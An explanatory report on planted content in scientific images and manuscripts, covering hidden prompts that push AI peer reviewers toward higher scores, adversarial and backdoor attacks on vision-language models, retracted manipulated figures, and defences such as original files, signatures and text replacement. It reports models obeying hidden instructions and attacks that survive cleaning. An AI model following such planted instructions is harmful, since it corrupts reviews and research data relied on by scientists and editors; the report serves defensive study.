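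Other tests of the same prompts found little effect. In 2025, Collu and colleagues put five wordings from real manuscripts into two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review them repeatedly. The prompts had no measurable effect, while the team's own stronger prompts did raise the scores. But the unaltered papers had already averaged about 8 out of 10 in an earlier trial, which left little room for scores to rise. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) had the same problem with rejected ICLR papers from arXiv, which already scored above the acceptance borderline unaltered, possibly because authors had improved those versions in response to the reviews. Janis Keuper's test on 1,000 ICLR papers, as summarised by Gharami and colleagues, found that simple white text could strongly raise ratings and that many models leaned towards acceptance without it.

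Newer models vary widely in how easily hidden instructions sway them. In May 2026, Li, Xiong and colleagues published tests of 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. They hid one blunt instruction by altering the font, so that the page showed harmless words but software extracted the instruction. With Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction raised the scores of 76% of papers that had originally scored below 8, and lifted 71% to at least 8. With GPT-5.4, these figures were 9.5% and 1.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, scores rose for 9% to 13% of such papers, depending on the conference.

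These results seem to conflict with PaperGuard's 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models tested were different, but the wording may matter more. PaperGuard used 12 variants, some of them disguised, and a model that resists the famous phrase may still follow a less obvious one. ICML's trap showed that hidden text still reaches current models. In experiments shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the trap's instruction over 80% of the time, although it asked for two harmless phrases, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request for a better score.

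### What the conferences forbid

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* bans prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject every paper by an author involved, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. ICLR treats a hidden prompt as collusion if it leads to a positive AI-written review, and requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models. ICML defines prompt injection as inserting text, so the definition doesn't cover a perturbed figure, but the general ban on interfering with peer review probably would.

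The organisers' own hidden prompts have caused some confusion. NeurIPS adopted ICML's approach for 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, noticed a hidden prompt after converting a PDF to a Word document. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and rejected the paper, then withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

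## Has this happened outside the laboratory, and who is responsible?

Altered and generated images have got past reviewers at leading journals, and in some fields they are common. But there seems to be no confirmed case in which a planted image misled automated image analysis and someone then published or acted on the result. This is only slightly reassuring, because such a case would leave very little trace.

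### A ruler in the *New England Journal of Medicine*

On 18 April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a photograph of black casts that doctors had taken from the airways of an 87-year-old man after a forest fire. A tape measure at the top showed the casts' size. Eleven days later the journal retracted the item because its authors had used an AI tool to move the tape measure. *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery* (Retraction Watch, 2026) quotes their statement in the notice that they "were unaware of Journal policies on image manipulation". It was the journal's first retraction since 2020.

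A commenter on PubPeer, a website where people discuss published papers, had noticed that the numbers on the tape between 30 and 40 ran 1, 3, something illegible, then 4. One of the authors, Xiangdong Mu, replied that straightening the tape had scrambled the numbers and changed nothing else. The authors sent their original images to the journal but declined to send them to the news site Futurism. The photograph was altered, but nobody has established that it shows something the doctors never observed.

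Altering the tape is especially harmful to automated analysis because programs can use it to convert pixels into centimetres. If the marks labelled 1 and 3 are really one centimetre apart, a program that set its scale from those labels would treat the gap as two centimetres and report every cast as twice its real length. There is no sign that anyone ran such a program on the photograph.

Other known cases were cruder. Nan Li (2026), in *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI, tricking even academic journals*, mentions two papers retracted in 2024 whose AI-generated figures showed biologically impossible structures. In August 2025 the journal *Medicine* retracted a report of a man whose heart was in his abdomen. The images apparently came from a 2015 satirical paper, and the report's author has admitted it was fake, according to The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author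 Admits to Fake Report*.

People caught these images because they contained something absurd. A careful forger would avoid that, so the known cases are probably the clumsy ones. Zhang and colleagues looked for retracted papers with AI-generated images to include in their AEGIS benchmark and found only a few confirmed cases.

### The closest cases of misled software

The closest case outside the laboratory is a collection of children's faces labelled autistic or not autistic. Researchers trained neural networks on it and published the results. Springer Nature has since retracted 38 publications over the dataset (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*). But the retired engineer who assembled the collection told a critic that the aim was to help detect autism early, so this looks like bad data rather than planted content.

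The networks may not have learned anything about faces. The autistic children's photographs came from websites about autism, and the others came from across the internet. A network could score well by recognising differences between the sources, such as lighting or picture quality, and the score would hold up under cross-validation, as scores do after an enhancement attack.

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, ran a deliberate test with text. She invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, chatbots from Microsoft and Google were describing it as real by April 2024, although at least one of the preprints included the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The preprint server posted one of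 the two, *Bixonimania* by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), only on 6 May, so the April answers must have drawn on the other material.

Scientists then cited the preprints. On 30 March 2026 the journal *Cureus* retracted a study of dark skin around the eyes, the same subject as the hoax. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), listed under Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. The planted material reached a journal, but the notice doesn't establish whether a chatbot supplied the reference or the authors copied it from elsewhere.

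*Misconduct Detection* (Brookes, 2025) describes another case, in which a journal answered allegations about a paper by stating that the screening program Proofig had found no problems, although PubPeer commenters had documented widespread ones. Brookes has reported manipulated images since 2011, but this is one investigator's account, and the program missed the problems rather than being the target of an attack. Still, it is a real example of an editor treating a program's failure to find problems as evidence that there were none.

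### Why a real case would be hard to find

Once software has converted a planted image into a number, the image no longer appears in the record. To confirm a case, someone would have to suspect the number, find the image, show that it was false, and establish that software had read it without a person looking first. Retraction notices usually cover the image but not who used it later.

A wrong reading caused by a manipulated image also looks like an ordinary mistake. Image-analysis agents often fail on authentic images, so a laboratory that discovers a bad result has good reason to blame the tool and no particular reason to suspect an attack. Nobody routinely checks published images for adversarial perturbations.

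There is also reason to think such attacks really are rare. An author who wants a paper to report a sixfold increase can fade a band or type a 6 into the table, and doesn't need to deceive a program. Fooling the software mainly helps people who can't write the result themselves, such as saboteurs or someone publishing a dataset for others to use. It also helps authors facing an AI reviewer, and some have tried it with hidden prompts. The lack of confirmed cases could therefore mean either that attacks are rare or that they go undetected.

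### How common problem images are

Bucci (2018), in *Automatic detection of image manipulations in the biomedical literature*, used software to screen randomly chosen open-access papers and had an expert check the results. Two later studies began as systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question, and became investigations of the papers' images. *Fraudulent studies are undermining the reliability of systematic reviews* (Berrío and Kalliokoski, 2025) examined laboratory research on depression. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) examined treatments for the brain injury that follows one kind of stroke.

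| Papers examined | Number | Share with suspected image problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random open-access papers (Bucci) | 1,364 | 5.7% |
| Those of the random papers with gel images, such as blots (Bucci) | 299 | 21.7% |
| One journal, *Cell Death and Disease*, 2010–2014 (Bucci) | 1,546 | 8.6% |
| Depression studies with images (Berrío and Kalliokoski) | not given in the abstract | 19% |
| Animal studies of early brain injury (Aquarius and colleagues) | 608 | 39.3% |

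The 39.3% applies only to the field that Aquarius and colleagues investigated, which they chose because its results looked implausible, with hundreds of compounds apparently working in animals and none in patients. Bucci's 5.7% is a better guide to biomedical papers in general, but it comes from 2014 papers, and the software looked only for copied and reused images. None of these figures measures AI-generated forgeries, which duplicate finders tend to miss.

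Journals have corrected far fewer articles than researchers have flagged. Aquarius and colleagues counted 243 problematic articles, including four with problems unrelated to images. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55, retracted 19, attached an expression of concern to 7 and marked 5 as under investigation. If no article appears in two of those groups, 157 of the 243 (65%) had received no public response. In nine of the 55 corrected articles, some problems remained or Aquarius and colleagues found new ones after the correction.

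A low retraction rate is poor evidence that a journal's papers are sound. Cureus advertises that it has retracted only 227 of its 108,394 published articles, or 0.2%, but the rate could be low because few of its papers are bad or because few people have checked them.

Publicity seems to help get suspect papers corrected or retracted. Brookes compared 274 papers discussed on a blog about suspected fraud with 220 that were still waiting to be posted when legal threats closed the blog. Journals had corrected or retracted papers in the first group seven times as often. Brookes didn't assign papers to the groups at random, so the worst cases may have been posted first.

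### Where a false image goes next

Authors can reuse one image as evidence for several results. Of the problematic articles Aquarius and colleagues found, 133 shared images with other articles. Some of those images reappeared under different labels in Alzheimer's research (Retraction Watch, *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury*, 2025).

*RETRACTION* (2026), a notice from April 2026, concerns a rat study published in November 2014. The publisher found that the study contained images the authors had published elsewhere with different descriptions, and that two sets of bands had appeared in other articles. Those bands showed beta-actin and GAPDH, two proteins that laboratories commonly use as loading controls. Software that divided the protein signal by those bands would have corrected one experiment with a control from another, and the resulting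 ratio would have looked normal.

Forged blots can distort a meta-analysis, which pools results from several studies. Suppose ten laboratories test a treatment that does nothing. Six report no change in a protein, and four publish forged blots showing three times as much of it. A meta-analysis would usually average the logarithms of these ratios. With equal weights, the result is 3^0.4 ≈ 1.55, a false increase of 55%. Berrío and Kalliokoski found that the suspect studies in their review could bias its findings.

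Aquarius and colleagues abandoned their original review because they noticed the duplicated images. One of them, Kimberley Wever, said in The Transmitter's *Image integrity issues create new headache for subarachnoid hemorrhage research* that nobody should base recommendations for patient studies on this evidence. A program that extracted only the numbers would have collected hundreds of positive results without seeing the images that made the reviewers stop. Research agents accepted altered tables in about half of test runs, so they might well have pooled these results.

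Copies of a dataset can also stay online after the original is removed. The creator of the autism collection moved the files to Google Drive, and the copies that other Kaggle users had posted disappeared only after The Transmitter asked about them. Retracting a paper doesn't change a model already trained on its images, and anyone who assembles training data from published figures will include false ones that no journal has flagged.

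Not every false image spreads through research, though. According to The Scientist, nobody had cited any of the six papers that *Medicine* retracted for showing the misplaced heart. The airway photograph reached the news within days, but the journal retracted it within two weeks, before it could have had much influence on other studies.

### Fabrication, falsification and intent

Under the US Office of Research Integrity's rule, fabrication means making up results, and falsification means changing or omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research. Generating a blot for an experiment nobody ran is fabrication, and reducing a real band's intensity from 40 to 20 is falsification. Bucci classes pasting a copied object into an image as fabrication, and presenting an old image as a different experiment as falsification. *Research misconduct and medical journals*, written by medical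 editors, also treats image manipulation as falsification.

These definitions concern the effect on the record, so they probably cover attacks on software too. An author who invisibly alters an image to make a program report a false number has still changed data and misrepresented the research. But the US rule would do little about an anonymous stranger who uploads a poisoned dataset.

The rule's test of intent or recklessness would not settle a case like the airway photograph. The authors altered it on purpose but say they didn't know the journal's policies, which is different from making an honest error about the data. Under the US definition, the harder question would be whether moving the ruler misrepresented the findings. Readers commenting on Retraction Watch's article disagreed about the penalty. One thought a correction with the original photograph would have been fairer, and another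 asked how anyone could trust the rest of an image whose scale the authors had changed.

Aquarius and colleagues treat every problematic article in their set as potential misconduct that needs investigation, because problems across so many institutions are unlikely to all be innocent. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence about any one author. After contacting authors or editors or looking again, they found that seven of the 250 articles they had first marked as suspicious were not problematic.

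### Publishers' rules, and whether authors follow them

Publishers disagree about AI images. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allows AI tools in preparing material but requires authors to disclose them, along with any changes to images, at submission. Hu and colleagues cite several major publishers and venues that restrict or prohibit AI-generated figures. Gustavo Monnerat, a deputy editor at *The Lancet*, argues in *The NEJM Retraction and the Rules of AI in Research* that using AI isn't automatically a problem but failing to disclose or document it is.

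Disclosure rules have a poor record with AI-generated text. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on 7,251 articles and found that only 6 of the 195 it flagged (3.1%) disclosed AI use. The true disclosure rate could be higher, because if the detector wrongly flagged just 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 would be false positives. Even so, *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites other large-scale evidence that journal policies haven't produced reliable disclosure. Reminders may help when honest authors forget the rule, but forgers have no reason to comply.

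### Should the honest user take the blame?

Someone who knowingly plants a false image is responsible for it, whether it misleads a reader or corrupts a program's output. Responsibility is harder to assign when a scientist trusted a tool and published its false result in good faith.

The argument for holding that scientist responsible is that authors vouch for their data, however they obtained it. The *New England Journal of Medicine* tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative and be wrong. MedicalBrief reports that Tim Kersjes, who works on research integrity at Springer Nature, told MedPage Today that researchers should always consider the source and legitimacy of data. Some warnings are also easy to find. The autism collection's description said that its photographs came from websites, so a researcher who read it and used the photographs anyway had a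 fair chance to avoid the error.

However, experienced researchers did no better than chance at spotting forged blots, so blaming someone for missing one punishes them for bad luck. It may also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. There is also no agreed standard for what a careful user should have caught. Cochrane's *Why systematic reviewers should lead the charge for research integrity* warns that people use many methods to identify problematic studies without agreeing on which works best, and that unvalidated methods can lead people to condemn honest work.

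The fairest standard probably separates correcting the paper from blaming its author. A scientist who learns that a published number came from a planted image should correct the paper, whoever planted the image. Blame should depend on whether the scientist skipped a check that was available and reasonable at the time, such as opening the image or reading where the dataset came from. Merely knowing that a tool makes mistakes wouldn't normally count as recklessness under the US rule.

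Journals are better placed than most users to deal with manipulated images, because they can ask for original files before publication and correct the record afterwards. The airway photograph passed review with visibly scrambled numbers, which was a failure of review as well as of the authors. Acting after a warning matters more, because an editor can miss a good forgery through no fault of their own but chooses to leave a documented duplication unanswered for years.

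The tool's maker bears little responsibility for a forged blot that its software measured correctly. It bears more when the software invents a reading or copies a planted label, because the maker can test for those failures and publish how often they occur, which an individual laboratory often can't do. When *Nature* asked about bixonimania, OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information, according to Futurism. Around that time ChatGPT called the disease "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it told *Nature* that the disease was real.

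## Which checks stop planted content from becoming data?

No single check stops every kind of planted content. Comparing a figure with its original file can expose a forged band, but it won't stop a model from copying its answer from a caption. Covering the words in a picture prevents some of that copying but doesn't detect the forged band. Following the example blot (treated band 120, untreated band 40, true ratio 3) from the camera to the spreadsheet shows where each check would work.

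### Comparing the figure with the original file

The original file is the image as the instrument saved it, before anyone cropped or brightened it. Suppose the treated band measures 120 in that file, the untreated band 40 and both loading controls 80, while in the published figure they measure 180, 30 and 120. Multiplying the whole original by 1.5 would give the published values for the treated band and the controls, but the untreated band would be 60, so somebody must have changed that band separately. An editor can find this by comparing the two sets of measurements, without having to recognize a forgery by eye, which is useful because experienced researchers did no better than guessing on forged blots.

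Anyone can also re-measure a published blot and compare the result with the bar chart beside it. Brookes does this with ImageJ, the free program on which Fiji is built, which plots the darkness along each lane. A usable band gives a bell-shaped peak. A clipped or rounded top means the band is saturated and the measurement unreliable, and Brookes sees this as a good time to ask the authors for the original. A mismatch with the bar chart is only a reason to ask questions, since many authors measure the original and then adjust the contrast for the figure. Raising the contrast by 50% to 75% and lowering the brightness can also reveal some pasted bands.

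Comparing a published image with its original fails if the original is false too. A forger can alter the file before archiving it, or generate a full-length blot to match the cropped one. Even an authentic original doesn't help if somebody swapped the samples before taking the picture.

### How signing works, and what it can't cover

A digital signature makes it harder to pass off an altered file as the original. The instrument computes a hash, a short string of characters that any program can recalculate from the file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, but a hash alone is weak protection because a forger can compute a new one for the altered file. The instrument therefore produces the signature by combining the hash with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The manufacturer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the signature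 came from the instrument and belongs to this exact file, but which cannot be used to make a new signature.

If a saboteur fades the treated band from 120 to 40 after capture, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The signature can also protect the time, the exposure and the instrument's serial number if the instrument includes them in the data it signs.

A signature is no evidence about the sample, because the instrument signs whatever reaches its sensor. The signature will still be valid if a researcher loads three times as much material into the treated lane, swaps two tubes or photographs a forged blot on a screen. It will also be valid for a slide with a wrong diagnosis written on it in ink, or a file in which the user typed "treated" for the untreated lane. The signature is worthless if someone has stolen the private key or tricked the instrument into signing an imported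 picture.

Ordinary processing breaks a signature as well. Cropping the blot for publication creates a new file, so the laboratory has to keep the signed original and a record of every later step. Miura and Nørrelykke recommend publishing that record for all image analysis, signed or not. They argue that rerunning the same analysis on the same data is the only kind of reproducibility that can feasibly be verified before publication. Rerunning the analysis would catch a 6 that somebody typed into the table, but not a 6 that comes from an altered original, which the signature is meant to catch.

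### Three steps for journals

Luo and colleagues, whose forged blots fooled experienced reviewers, propose this workflow for journals:

1. At submission, authors must supply original, uncropped images, such as full-length blots and time-stamped photographs.
2. Editorial staff screen each image's metadata and immediately flag files whose record of origin is missing.
3. Peer reviewers look for biological inconsistencies, such as a band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows impossibly fast, and spend less effort on traces of digital editing.

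The first step is the strongest, because it gives the journal something to compare with the figure. The second is easy to evade. Brookes tells investigators who want to stay anonymous how to remove a file's metadata on a PC in a few clicks, and a forger can do the same or write in false details. Honest authors may also lose metadata when they export a figure. The third step is plausible but untested. Luo and colleagues think image generators often make biological mistakes, but their reviewers weren't told to look for them, so the study can't show whether looking would help.

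From January 2021 to May 2022, the American Association for Cancer Research used the program Proofig to screen 1,367 papers that its journals had accepted. Kolodkin-Gal, the founder of Proofig, reports that the association had to contact authors about 207 papers (15%), that four papers were withdrawn, and that almost all the other cases showed no sign of intent. This is the seller's account, and the problems were things like mistaken duplications, so the trial is weak evidence about generated images. But it does suggest that an editor can ask about a suspicious image without accusing anyone, and that the usual result will be a correction.

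### Sending the model only pixels

A laboratory can keep a caption from the model by saving the pixels as a new file with a neutral name, sending only that file, and asking how strong the bands in lanes 1 and 2 are. Ordinary code then looks up which lane held the treated cells. A caption that claims a tenfold increase can't affect the answer, although words inside the picture still can. For AI reviewers, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) similarly recommends isolating suspicious metadata and treating a manuscript as untrusted data rather than as part of the reviewing prompt.

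Güler and colleagues recommend removing metadata before a model reads the image, because a single planted word there was enough to reverse diagnoses. Luo and colleagues, however, want editors to treat missing metadata as a warning. A laboratory can follow both recommendations by keeping the original image intact and removing metadata only from the copy that goes to the model.

A small conventional program should then read the metadata from the original and accept only expected fields in the expected form. For example, a pixel width must be a number, and a channel name must be on the laboratory's list. A sentence planted in the channel name would fail that check, and even if it passed, the program contains no language model that could follow it. A research agent that can run code should get only the stripped copy, with no access to the folder containing the original, because it might otherwise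 open the metadata itself.

A format check doesn't catch a false number, such as a recorded pixel width of 1.0 micrometres where the true value is 0.5. The program can compare the value with the microscope's calibration, or with the scale bar in the picture. A bar that is 100 pixels long and labelled 50 micrometres implies a pixel width of 0.5 micrometres. When the two sources disagree, a person has to find out which one is wrong.

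### Covering the words without losing the scale

Software can also find the words inside a picture and cover them, but it has to remove their meaning to work. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested two open models on 600 pictures with misleading text, and the models averaged 57.1% accuracy. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised the average only to 64.6%. Deleting the text, garbling it or replacing it with something neutral raised the average to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% the models reached on the clean pictures.

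The QuISE defence looks for text in the image that could affect the answer and makes two copies of the image, each with different unrelated words in place of that text. The model answers the same question about both copies. If the two answers agree, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the model's answer for the original image. In tests on 8,558 attacked cases per model, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that the text had caused and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. Prompting the model to inspect suspicious text before answering corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors and made 2.3% to 13.0% of the correct answers wrong. The tests used three small open models and GPT-4.1-mini, all older than current models, and included no attacks designed to get around the defence.

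Other defences target instructions. *Devil in the Lens*, a 2026 study of smart glasses, describes a filter that uses a language model to score each piece of text in a picture for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, then blurs anything that scores above 0.7. On one task in the study, the filter cut the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 100% to 11.5%. It would probably miss the planted diagnoses in the skin-lesion test, because the single word "benign" doesn't look like an instruction.

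A laboratory could also keep the words and have a separate program extract them and pass them to the model marked as untrusted. But telling a model how to behave is only a partial safeguard. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), the prompt told models to use a software tool only if the user's request required it. A line of text in a document image still made GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 use the tool exactly as the attacker wanted in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85%. A model that refuses a planted command may still copy a planted result.

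Fainter text is harder to notice but can make the attack less reliable. In *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), the success rate fell from 64% to 18% as the text blended further into its background, so some text that is too faint for software to find will also be too faint for the model to follow. This trade-off doesn't always hold, since GPT-4o followed dark grey text on black about as well as conspicuous text in the 2024 test on cancer scans.

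Covering every word would also remove scale bars, axis numbers and lane labels. Lu and colleagues measured the effect on clean pictures, using questions that could be answered only by reading the text. Three open models kept 37 to 42 percentage points more of their normal performance when the software replaced words than when it deleted them. Even with replacement, Qwen2.5-VL lost about a fifth of its normal performance.

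Replacement does better because the software keeps its original answer when its answers for the two copies differ. If the question is how wide a cell is, the copies have different nonsense where "50 µm" used to be, so the answers are likely to differ. But for the same reason, QuISE offers little protection against a false scale label.

Sorting the text in research images by its function would be safer. Software can cover words that state a result, such as "3×" or "tumour", and should pass words that define a measurement to the program that reads the metadata. If the scale bar gives 0.5 micrometres per pixel and the model or a segmentation program measures a cell as 40 pixels wide, ordinary arithmetic gives a width of 20 micrometres. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) does part of this sorting for ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images that contains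 ink marks and rulers. It supplies masks for the main types of artefact, so a user could cover the ink and leave the ruler visible.

Charts are harder, because their axis numbers both define the measurement and give part of the result. A laboratory that needs the values should ask the authors for the data.

### Re-reading altered copies

A perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so cropping, resizing or recompressing the image may break it. A laboratory can ask the model the same question about several altered copies and investigate any answer that changes.

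If a model's answer stays the same after an image is compressed or cleaned, that is weak evidence that the image wasn't manipulated, because newer attacks survive these changes well. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tested six commercial models with 100 pairs of images each. The 2026 paper reports that its attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without any defence, 80.3% after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 68.8% on average across six ways of cleaning the image. An older attack's success rate fell from 63.8% to 42.8% on the same tests.

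Compression and smoothing discard fine detail, so attackers have moved their changes into coarser patterns. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) took this approach. Against Claude, it beat an older attack by 9.3 percentage points after JPEG compression and by 16 points after cropping. Random resizing, small rotations and compression each weakened the attack in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), but none eliminated it. The attack in *Medusa* (2025), on a medical system that retrieves reference material, also persisted through four cleaning methods.

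Harsher cleaning works better but damages the image. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it. DiffPure stopped every attack on four open models, but three of them lost about a third of their performance on ordinary tasks, mainly on documents, charts and web pages, because the process erases fine text. A cleaned micrograph would also contain detail added by the generator, so measurements taken from it would be unreliable.

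AVERT, the team's own defence, removes the unusual signals that an image causes inside the model and checks whether the model's answer then becomes much less likely. It also checks whether the answer would be just as likely after an unrelated question, such as a sum. The model answers again, without the unusual signals, only if either check raises suspicion. Average attack success fell from 86–90% to at most 0.6%, and the models kept at least 96% of their performance.

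When attackers knew how AVERT worked and designed their attacks to evade it, 23% to 26% of the attacks succeeded on Qwen2-VL. Users of Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT can't run AVERT, because it needs access to a model's internals. The test used attacks that force a particular output, such as a web link. AVERT's second check would probably miss a perturbation that makes diseased tissue look healthy, because the model's answer would still depend on the question.

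Simple cleaning does much worse against an attacker who expects it. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the attackers included the cleaning step in their calculations. Their success rate recovered to 82.5–93% against JPEG compression, 97–98% against blurring and about 99% against reducing the number of brightness levels. They had also planted a backdoor in the model beforehand, so an attacker who can change only the image would probably succeed less often. Jain and colleagues also conclude in their survey that cleaning takes little computation but only partly protects against attackers who adapt.

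### Using a second tool that fails differently

For the example blot, the best check on a vision-language model is an ordinary program that measures bands. It doesn't read the caption, and tiny pixel changes barely affect its ratio. The laboratory can investigate any answer from the model that is far from 3, such as a "tenfold" copied from the caption. But if somebody had forged the untreated band, both tools would report 6, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the forgery.

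A second vision-language model is less useful, since it may share an encoder with the first and be fooled by the same perturbation. It may still catch what the first one misses, because models can have different weaknesses. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that, against GPT-4o, typed attacks were about five times as effective as attacks written in an image. They were about twice as effective against Claude and about equally effective against Qwen3-VL and Mistral. A defence that works on one model may therefore fail on another. Asking the same model again does little against a planted word, because the models in the skin-lesion test almost always repeated the wrong answer.

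The comparison will also raise many false alarms if the model only looks at the image, so it makes more sense with an agent that can crop the image and measure it with code.

### Making the model point to its evidence

The model can also return a box marking each band it used and the brightness inside. Ordinary code then repeats the measurement in the same places. If the model took "tenfold" from the caption, the code will find a ratio of about 3, and the software can reject the answer before it enters the spreadsheet. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes similar proposals for peer review, in which AI would produce evidence and checks that people can audit instead of imitating scores.

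A written explanation is weaker evidence than a box that someone can measure again. In the surgical-video tests, asking for reasoning helped one model and hurt another. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could flag contradictions, such as when a model notes active red fluid and then reports no bleeding. With the false overlay, Qwen 2.5-VL judged the colour correctly in 87% of cases but gave the right verdict in only 67%. It therefore got the colour right and the verdict wrong in at least 20% of cases. Roughly, then, the check might catch at least 60% of its wrong verdicts. The study didn't test the check or measure how often it would flag cases without an attack. The check would help less with GPT-o4-mini-high, which judged the blood's flow correctly in only 37% of cases and gave the right verdict equally often.

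### Testing the number itself

Some false results are physically or arithmetically impossible. Brookes notes that a blot can typically measure only about a tenfold range, so a 40-fold increase from a single blot is questionable. An average of 3.20 tumours across 12 mice is impossible because the total would be 38.4, and tumours are counted in whole numbers. Researchers call this check the GRIM test, and it works just as well on cell counts.

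Another test counts the last digits of a long list of measurements, which should be spread about evenly from 0 to 9. Brookes does this in a spreadsheet and, to avoid false alarms, uses it only on more than 500 values, with a threshold of p = 0.001. The test is good at exposing made-up numbers, but it would miss a forged blot, because the program really did measure the forged pixels and the 6 is well within the possible range.

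Research agents kept most poisoned tables out of their conclusions with a provenance audit, in which they relied most on comparison with related datasets. A laboratory can do a simpler version of this check by grouping its results by source. If a treatment works only in one contractor's images, those are the first to inspect.

Independent replication can catch every kind of planted content, as long as the second team makes its own images and doesn't reuse the first team's files or labels. But a failed replication is poor evidence that someone planted anything. Miura and Nørrelykke cite estimates that about half of preclinical studies can't be replicated, and a well-known project that reproduced only 6 of 53 landmark studies. If 2% of findings came from planted images and never replicated, and half of the rest also failed to replicate, planted images would account for about 4% of the failures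 (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5)).

Experts can review a sample of the results, but a random sample is better at measuring common errors than at finding rare ones. If 200 of 10,000 results come from planted images, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 10 do, the chance is 14%. A laboratory should therefore also have experts review the results whose removal would change its conclusion and those on which its tools disagree. The experts need the original files as well as the results.

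### What each check catches

Apart from the figures from tests, the entries in this table follow from how each check works and are not measured results.

| Check | Forged image | Planted words | Perturbation | Altered dataset | Attacker who knows about the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the original file | Changes after capture | Words added after capture | Changes after capture | Only if someone else holds the originals | Has to forge the original too |
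| Verify a signed capture record | Changes after capture | Words added after capture | Changes after capture | Changed files, but not swapped labels | Has to steal the key or stage the sample |
| Send the model only pixels | No | Captions, file names and metadata | No | False descriptions | Puts the words in the picture |
| Replace words in the picture | No | Corrected 68–75% of errors in one test | No | No | Not tested |
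| Re-read altered copies | No | Only if the crop leaves the words out | Some, fewer with newer attacks | No | Usually wins |
| Measure with ordinary software too | No | Yes | Yes, for average brightness | No | Has to change the bands visibly |
| Re-measure where the model points | No | Yes, if the answer is a measurement | Often | No | Not tested |
| Test physical and arithmetical limits | Impossible results only | Impossible results only | Impossible results only | Impossible results only | Chooses a believable number |
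| Compare with related datasets | If the result is unusual | If the result is unusual | If the result is unusual | If the result is unusual | Can publish several false datasets that agree |
| Replicate independently | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has to interfere with the replication too |

The table leaves out AI detectors because they are too inaccurate to settle a case, but a journal can use one to choose which originals to inspect first. Journals can also search papers for known attack patterns, as Zhao and colleagues did.

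### Where to start

Published prices are scarce, so the order below, from cheapest to most expensive, is an estimate.

| Order | Small laboratory | Journal | Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep untouched originals and measure them with free software | Require original files at submission | Publish a hash for every file |
| 2 | Send models only pixels | Screen metadata and look for hidden text | Check metadata fields automatically |
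| 3 | Replace result-stating words and re-measure where the model points | Run a duplicate finder | Match new uploads against existing collections |
| 4 | Open a sample of images by hand | Have staff compare originals with figures | Have curators check a sample of labels |
| 5 | Repeat the experiment | Pay for expert review or a replication | Ask an outside laboratory to repeat a sample of the images |

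A small laboratory gets the most from the first row, since ImageJ is free and the measurements take minutes. In Miura and Nørrelykke's experience, even a few days of training in quantitative image analysis also strongly reduces accidental mishandling. To screen its own figures for duplicates, a laboratory can use FigCheck, which Brookes says offers one free check a week, or Proofig, which starts at about $1 an image.

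At that price, a journal would pay about $20 to screen a paper with 20 images. Staff time costs more, because someone has to look at every flag. Brookes lists several causes of false alarms, including an enlarged detail beside the full image, a preprint of the same paper and stock images that many cancer papers share. Reviewers shouldn't upload manuscripts to these services themselves. Brookes warns that this probably breaches the confidentiality of peer review, and that many of the companies are unclear about what they store or use for training.

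Hashes take little computation and let users confirm that a file hasn't changed since its deposit. They also help to find altered copies of a collection. If 95% of the files in a new upload have the same hashes as files in an older collection, the repository can inspect the remaining 5%. An enhancement attack changes every file, so none of the hashes would match and the upload would look new. To catch that, the repository needs the original collection for comparison and software that recognises similar images, which takes more computation than hashing.
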